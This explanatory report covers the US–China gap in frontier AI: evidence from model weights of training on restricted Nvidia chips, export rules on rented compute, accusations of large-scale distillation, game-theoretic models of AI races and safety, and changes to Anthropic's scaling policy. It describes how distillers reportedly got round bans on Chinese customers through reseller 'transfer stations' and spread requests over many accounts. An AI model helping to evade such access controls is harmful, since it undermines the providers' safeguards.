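Several of the best recent Chinese models appear to have been trained on American chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The evidence is in the models' weights. Before training, a computer fills the weights with random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 cores, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the pattern.

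The research group Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models released since April 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. In a test on 24 models whose developers had said which chips they used, the group's method was right every time. The group estimated that Kimi K3 and V4 Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months.

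Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that the traces don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Smugglers may have supplied some of the chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes a report that dealers took servers apart in South-East Asia and rebuilt them in China, though Nvidia said it had no evidence of this.

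Chinese companies could also rent Blackwell chips in other countries without breaking American rules. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP expected rented foreign capacity to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips already in a data centre if the operator later starts using them for such customers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100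 chips, an older type. Kimi K3's training seems to have needed far more.

Losing all rented capacity might not set China as a whole back by much. If Chinese developers lost a quarter of their computing power, the American advantage in computing power would rise from 16 times to about 21 times, which would add only six weeks to the American lead at IFP's rate. But some companies depend on rented chips far more than others. Moonshot AI prefers foreign providers for training, and a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could grow to 12 or more if it lost all access.

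### Have export controls widened the lag?

The lag has not grown since the controls began. It was longest soon afterwards, when Chinese developers were still trying to match GPT-4. This is evidence that the controls aren't pushing China steadily further behind, but it doesn't show how well Chinese developers would have done without them.

No one has seen what strict export controls would do, because the existing ones let chips through to China. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how errors in the 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, which DeepSeek used. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made about 3 million chip components for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough to provide the computing power of about a million H100s.

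Heim also explains that a country short of chips can still produce an excellent model, because an AI company can put most of its chips into one training run. The company can then have too few left to serve its customers, a shortage that benchmark scores don't reveal. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that within days of launching Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot AI acknowledged complaints that the model was slow.

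The direct evidence that chip shortages slow Chinese developers is mainly delays, like DeepSeek's in 2025. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. An insider said the new rule could push the launch into 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. But the rule was only days old at the time, and the insider blamed the existing delay partly on better defences against distillation. The controls have probably stopped Chinese developers from catching up faster, perhaps by a couple of months if the 60 per cent estimate is right, but there is little evidence yet that they have made the lag grow.

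### Efficiency, hiring and published research

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes Chinese developers as the world leaders in efficiency research. They have plenty of talent to draw on, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

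More efficient methods narrow the gap only if they help Chinese developers more than American ones. When DeepSeek publishes a better method, American companies can use it too, and they have more chips to use it on. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to invent faster than companies with many. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google also developed modern language models and the first reasoning models.

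Followers catch up more by copying ideas than by inventing their own. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Staff who change jobs bring knowledge with them, and rivals can learn from a published result which approach works, even if the details are secret. Training materials can also get cheaper with time. ChinaTalk notes that American companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell to others for far less a few months later.

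But copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, a training run might take another three months, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

### What distillation does

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets a developer that is behind skip some of the most expensive work. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The resulting models' answers contain good solutions, which the other developer can train on without having to find them itself.

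DeepSeek showed how well this works by using R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI gives their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
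| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA, so distillation transfers some skills much better than others. Epoch AI's rough guess is that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

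### The accusations and the denials

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of them and Moonshot AI for 3.4 million, so DeepSeek's share was tiny. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies, as Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate.

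On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and the FBI made the broadest accusation so far. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies concluded that these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round bans on Chinese customers, and spread their requests over many accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.ai had distilled reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

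The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale shows how much data the companies collected, not how much that data improved their models. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1. The list may refer to later versions of V3.

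They also accuse Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and switched it off for everyone after the US government barred foreigners on 12 June from using it. Fable 5's answers could therefore have influenced only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

Moonshot AI said in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, the model's internal structure. The Chinese government called the agencies' claims unfounded and described distillation as common practice, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American developers use it too, mostly on their own models, so the dispute is about access without permission.

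Moonshot AI's explanation could be true even if the company also distilled other developers' models, because a new architecture and distilled training data can both improve a model. Insiders have since contradicted the company's broader denial. One told Reuters that Moonshot AI had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get.

### How much progress depends on American models?

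IFP's estimate of six and a half months is the most specific. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following the leaders is somewhat larger, because it also includes cheaper data, copied methods and stolen secrets.

The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. AI Futures Project puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15, a ratio of five to one. At IFP's rate, a fivefold advantage would produce a lag of about seven and a half months. This is close to the actual lag, so there is almost no difference for distillation to explain. IFP's ratio is probably more relevant because it compares the leading developers instead of whole countries, but a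 modest error in it would change the estimate by months.

IFP also based its estimate partly on the R1 experiments, in which the students learned from the teacher's full reasoning. American companies hide most of their models' reasoning, so their rivals may learn less from each answer. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks commentators have oversold distillation. He accepts that it gives a model a good start in reasoning, but doesn't accept that it drives most Chinese progress or that progress would slow substantially without it. Epoch AI notes that developers still have to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

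The strengths of Chinese models are some evidence that distillation matters. ChinaTalk points out that MiniMax and Alibaba mainly collected examples of programming and long tasks that use tools, and Chinese models come closest to the frontier in some of that work. But customer demand could also explain why they are strong there.

ByteDance offers a more direct test, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. Nobody has measured the size of the effect. Another test began in the autumn, when Anthropic said its new defences had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If IFP is right and the defences last, the Chinese lag should grow by several months during 2027. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Companies can hide a model's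 reasoning but not the code it writes or the tools it uses on a customer's computer, and rivals can learn from both.

Without new American models, Chinese developers could still improve their algorithms, run their own reinforcement learning and train larger models as they got more chips. Those chips often come from American designers, but the pace of American model progress doesn't affect their supply. It does affect the supply of fresh answers to train on, newly proven methods and discounted datasets. On IFP's figures, China without distillation would fall to about 13 months behind and stay there, provided the leaders kept advancing and the ratio of computing power stayed the same. That estimate doesn't cover a slowdown by the leaders, which would also deprive followers of new material.

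### Why it is hard to overtake

A follower can skip the leader's failed experiments because it already knows what is possible and roughly how to do it. Once it reaches the frontier, it has to go through its own failed experiments, with fewer chips, and has no stronger model to distill from. Zhang told his staff that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the leaders that way. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, expressed a similar worry in 2024, saying that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to original work.

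Dependence on other companies' models can also become a habit. AI Under Heaven reports that a shortage of chips and good data led some Chinese developers to distil Claude because it was faster than building their own training systems. A company needs those systems to keep improving once it has no one left to copy.

Chinese developers could still overtake the leaders. A company that saves money on catching up can spend it on an original advance, and a single advance can change a lot, as reasoning models did. Followers can also surpass the models they distil from in particular skills by adding their own training. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true and gave GLM-5.1's hacking ability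 as an example. But to lead in general ability, a follower would probably need either much more computing power or an advance that the leaders could not quickly copy.

### Will the lag grow or shrink?

Forecasters disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In June 2026, after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Elon Musk predicted that China would match that month's frontier by early 2027. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Earlier in the year, Tang had said that the gap might be widening.

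If the trends Mozilla estimated continue, open-weight models will catch up with closed ones in the summer of 2027. That extrapolation deserves little weight, because METR has tested few recent Chinese models and the American models released since September have been unusually strong. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, which is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace. They gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5), so they would draw level in about 11 months.

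In April Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls and limited chip production held China back. It was less sure about the longer term, when Chinese chip makers might catch up. AI Futures Project expected the difference in computing power to stay about the same through 2027.

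Recent events make a longer lag more likely. An insider told Reuters that Moonshot AI's next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. If the time between a company's major releases doubles from six months to 12, its average lag grows by three months, even if each new model is just as close to the frontier at release. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because other developers release models in between.

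Anthropic made a bolder forecast in its paper *2028*, arguing that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and evasion of the export controls. The lower end is close to IFP's 13 months. The 24-month figure would require the American advantage in computing power to grow a great deal or AI itself to speed up American research. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

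AI-assisted research is the largest uncertainty. The leaders have the best models and the most chips to run them on, so they could use AI to improve their next models faster than their rivals can. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap within a few years even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. Suppose the best Chinese model is 12 points behind on Epoch AI's index and Chinese scores rise by 12 points a year, which puts it a year behind today's frontier. If AI assistance raised the leaders' pace to 20 points a year, the gap after a year would be 20 points, and Chinese developers would need another 20 months to reach the level the leaders had by then.

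The example is too pessimistic about Chinese developers because it assumes that they gain nothing from the same tools. According to the American agencies, MiniMax has already used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to write and check its software. Chinese developers could also distil the better models that AI-assisted research produces, unless the leading developers keep those models to themselves.

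## In theory, does a larger lead make developers safer?

In the simplest models of a technology race, a larger lead makes the leader safer, since the leader can take time for precautions and still win. Later models weaken that conclusion, because a laggard still in contention may take the largest risks and a leader that slows down may lose its lead. These results all depend on assumptions about what the racers want and how the race ends, so they apply to American and Chinese developers only as far as those assumptions do.

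### A race that only one team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Many later models extend it. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

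A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety *s*, the follower has two options:

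- If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- To overtake, it has to make up the difference in capability by taking fewer precautions. Its safety must be just below *s* − Δ, and so is its expected payoff.

The follower therefore stays behind as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, or complete safety if Δ ÷ *e* is more than 1.

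With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. The follower's expected payoff from staying behind is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would also give it an expected payoff of 0.3, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the follower could expect 0.36 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

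In this model, a lead of 1 is just large enough to offset the delay from complete safety. If that delay were 13 months (an invented figure), a lead of six and a half months would be a Δ of 0.5. That would allow complete safety if enmity is 0.5 or less, but only half of it if enmity is 1. Better techniques that halved the delay would have the same effect as doubling the lead, allowing complete safety at any level of enmity.

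In this model, once Δ is at least as large as *e*, overtaking isn't worth the risk to a laggard, even if the leader takes every precaution. But the model doesn't allow a laggard to catch up by learning, because each team's capability is fixed and the teams choose only once.

### More teams, and knowing where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on the number of teams and what they know about each other. They gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more in the race than cutting corners. The table gives the results of their formulas for µ = 2 and an enmity of 1.

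| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| no one's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the best team's lead over the second-best tends to shrink. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. At µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

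Less obviously, information can be harmful. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and enmity is 1. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. Publishing both capabilities makes the leader's safety equal to its lead, so a clear leader becomes more careful and a narrow leader becomes less careful. The leader's safety rises to 1 if the follower is at 0.2, and drops to 0.2 if the follower is at 1.0.

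On average, publishing teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and skill matters a lot. It can reduce the risk when both are low. For example, when enmity and the importance of skill (µ) are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its advantage in performance, at a rate that depends on how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.2 ahead after accounting for its precautions wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's choice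 approaches Δ ÷ *e*, so the older formula is a special case.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly raises a developer's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether publishing the size of the gap improves safety. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, where enmity is high, publication makes the race safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above 6.

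The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 of them and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, a public demonstration that the two sides were close, started the space race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so they are not independent evidence for it.

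Competition between developers of language models is probably fairly decisive, since computing power has translated into better models at a steady rate. Epoch AI and CAISI also publish estimates of the gap between developers. In the theoretical models of races, a decisive race with a publicly known gap is safe only if the gap is large.

### Laggards who still have a chance

The models so far leave out time, although a laggard's behaviour may depend on whether it expects to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn as the race goes on. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology without risk, unless its rival ends the race first. A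 disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's payoff by *e*.

How the laggard behaves depends on enmity and on its chance of winning with the technology it already has:

- A laggard whose technology is too weak to win has no reason to gamble. It waits, and the race is relatively safe.
- A laggard that doesn't mind losing very much also waits. If it catches up, both sides start to deploy, and the risk rises.
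- A laggard that is both hostile and capable enough to win cuts corners. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case the risk *falls* if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better.

A medium-sized lead can therefore be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large lead. Stafford and colleagues point out that outsiders might make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull further away, though they think reducing enmity may work better than either.

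Chinese developers do not seem to be in the dangerous position yet. Their best models are about as good as the best American models were six or seven months earlier, and those did not give any American company a decisive advantage over its rivals. Deploying recklessly today would therefore be unlikely to win the race for China. That could change if AI came close to giving its owner a decisive advantage, because a model six months behind might then be good enough to gamble on.

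Safety research can also backfire in this model. When enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, neither side deploys it while one of them is behind. Below about 17 per cent, both sides always deploy the most powerful version they can build. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would make each attempt safer, but it could raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Cutting the risk further would reduce the danger. At 21 per cent, the calculation assumes that the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour, so the real danger before the research could be higher.

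A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a pact, which needs no outside enforcement. When the rewards of winning are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is within a certain range.

Another group of models leaves out the initial lead and asks which habits spread as teams copy whoever does well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, introduced the approach, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) restates its main result for short races. Suppose that careless development is *k* times as fast as careful development. Teams would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway, when the risk of disaster lies between

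1 − 1 ÷ *k* and 1 − 1 ÷ (3*k*)

If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, teams need outside rules when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. At lower risks carelessness is better for the group as well, and at higher risks carefulness spreads by itself. If carelessness makes a team only 1.2 times as fast, because safety slows teams less, the range is 17 to 72 per cent. Carefulness then spreads by itself at somewhat lower risks, but the range in which teams need outside rules is wider.

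*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) replays a version of this game with language models as the players, and its rules show that a growing lead discourages the company behind only slowly. A careful company moves one step per round and a careless one moves one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. A careless company one step behind a careful leader needs two more rounds to draw level, and the chance that the race lasts that long is 64 per cent. If it is two steps behind, it needs four more rounds, and the chance is still 41 per cent.

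### Can the leader afford to pause?

Two models from 2026 are about a complete pause, which is closer to the current political argument than a choice of safety level. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. Winning safely is worth 1, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk that the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both states lose *C*.

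The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race in which luck plays a small part. It shows how high *C* must be before a state prefers to pause.

| A state pauses … | Both level | Leader, ahead by 0.2 | Laggard, behind by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| if its rival also pauses | 1.6 | at any cost | 3.6 |
| even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Suppose losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, so *C* = 2. If the states are level, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise. If one state is 0.2 ahead, it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to take advantage of the pause. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent, but it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 6, because only a win by the laggard is then dangerous.

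A laggard with almost no hope of winning is no easier to persuade to pause. Because the winner takes everything, such a laggard places no value on a rival's safe victory, so it gambles, having little to lose, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model it does the opposite. If a loser still got 30 per cent of the value of winning, a laggard 0.2 behind would join a pause once *C* reached 2.2, instead of 3.6.

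Here too, safer racing makes a joint pause harder to agree on. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15 per cent, two equal states would not join a pause until *C* reached 2.9, instead of 1.6. However, each would pause even if its rival kept racing once *C* reached 5.2, instead of 8.9, because Roussel and colleagues assume that a safer race is also slower.

In the second model, the leader can slow down and speed up as it likes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, between zero and the firms' maximum speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

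Whether the firms slow down depends on two thresholds for the risk of disaster:

- lower threshold = (1 − *g*)(α − β)
- upper threshold = (1 − *g*)α

Here α measures how much a firm's profits rise with its own capability, and β how much they fall with its rival's. Below the lower threshold, equal firms cannot sustain restraint. Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable, and a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Above the upper threshold, constant racing is no longer stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore favours pacing, but it never rules out a race.

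In the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader gives up its lead by slowing to the speed of safety research. The follower races until it draws level, and then both go slowly. The leader accepts this if it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level. In one example the follower never stops, and slowing down leaves the leader about 1.5 per cent worse off than racing from the start would. A leader that is already too far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

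Information about the rival's progress helps here. If a firm can develop a model in secret for some months before deploying it, it can break the arrangement and build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in some cases because the teams in their model choose only once and can't react to what they learn. Without an agreement, publishing that the gap is narrow can make a race worse, but an agreement to slow down needs accurate, recent measurements of both sides' models, including unreleased ones.

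According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lead also protects such an agreement by giving the leader more time to respond to a violation, because the follower first has to catch up. A follower catches up faster if it depends little on knowledge spreading from the leader. Since Chinese developers still learn a great deal from American models, an American lead should provide more time now than it would against an independent rival.

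### Evidence from structural biology

Economists have observed a similar trade-off between speed and quality in science. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends longer improving its work risks another team publishing first. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records objective measures of each structure's quality.

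Hill and Stein found that the proteins that looked most important in advance attracted more competition. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins faster, but the results were of lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first. This suggests that competition caused at least part of the drop in quality, and that it wasn't only because important proteins are harder to study.

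The study supports the basic assumption that people take less care when they fear losing a race, but it doesn't test whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful. Hill and Stein compared projects that attracted more or less competition, not teams with larger or smaller leads, and biologists often don't know how close their rivals are.

Haste in AI could also do more lasting harm, because a serious disaster might be impossible to undo, whereas other scientists can determine a poor protein structure again. On the other hand, the biologists had no reason to fear that their own carelessness, or a rival's, would ruin everyone, and that fear is the main reason to hold back in the models of AI races. The quality of a protein structure is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so AI developers may find it easier to cut corners unnoticed.

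### The assumptions most open to doubt

Most of these models end when one side wins. If the real race doesn't end that way, followers will build equally capable systems some months after the leader, and their precautions will matter too. Suppose the leader's system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the follower's a 50 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 45 per cent, however long the lead was.

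Emery-Xu and colleagues found that sharing responsibility for safety also weakens each side's efforts, because each state bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the version of their model where neither state knows its capability, if enmity is 0.9 and both states contribute equally to overall safety, each chooses 45 per cent less safety than when only the winner's precautions count. This doesn't apply where the risk was low enough for complete safety.

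The models also assume that safety work mainly slows developers down. Some safety work makes a language model more useful, because customers want a system that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. A reader commenting on *ai arms race*, a LessWrong page about Armstrong and colleagues' paper, argues that developers may need some kinds of safety to be effective at all. Developers would do this work even without a lead. The theory applies better to precautions that mostly protect other people, such as delaying a release to test whether a language model could help someone build a weapon.

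Developers may also differ in what they know about safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, but notes that a more realistic model would let them choose how much to invest. If the leader learns faster because it studies more capable systems, a lead could be worth more than these theoretical models suggest. If the leader shares what it learns, the follower may be safer too.

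The most serious problem is that developers compete within countries as well as between them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team in any country. On Epoch AI's index in mid-2026, OpenAI's best model was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's and about eight points ahead of the best Chinese one. Suppose that being completely safe would lower OpenAI's score by 16 points. Δ would then be 0.5 for its lead over China, but only about 0.02 for its lead over Anthropic. With enmity of 1 in both cases, competition from Anthropic would limit OpenAI's safety to 2 per cent, and a longer lead over China would not raise it.

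Enmity is presumably lower between two American companies than between rival states. But in this example, the companies' enmity would have to be below 0.04 for China to become the tighter limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) likewise finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed.

A government could make its country behave more like a single player by holding all its companies to the same rules, so that none loses ground to the others by being careful. The country's lead over foreign rivals would then matter more. But governments have rivalries of their own. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interests.

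## Do American and British developers let rivals' progress decide how careful they are?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written rivals' behaviour into their safety policies, mostly as a reason they might do less than they recommend for the whole industry. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without waiting for anyone else. Where competition did affect their decisions, the pressure probably came more from other American companies than from Chinese ones, which are much further behind.

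### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the first version, from 2023, the company accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

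Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and made new promises that depend on other developers. They are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, which covers three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
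- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations, and neither is one where a careless rival is close behind it. But it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix leaves out, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses.

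A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The appendix doesn't define a significant lead in months, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the company argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it was preparing for future competition rather than reacting to a particular rival.

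*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports a second reason, which has little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old pledge was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The change is therefore smaller than the headlines suggested, but it still matters because Anthropic would previously have had to revise its policy to carry on without adequate safeguards. The policy now allows this if Anthropic concludes that its lead is no longer significant.

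### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

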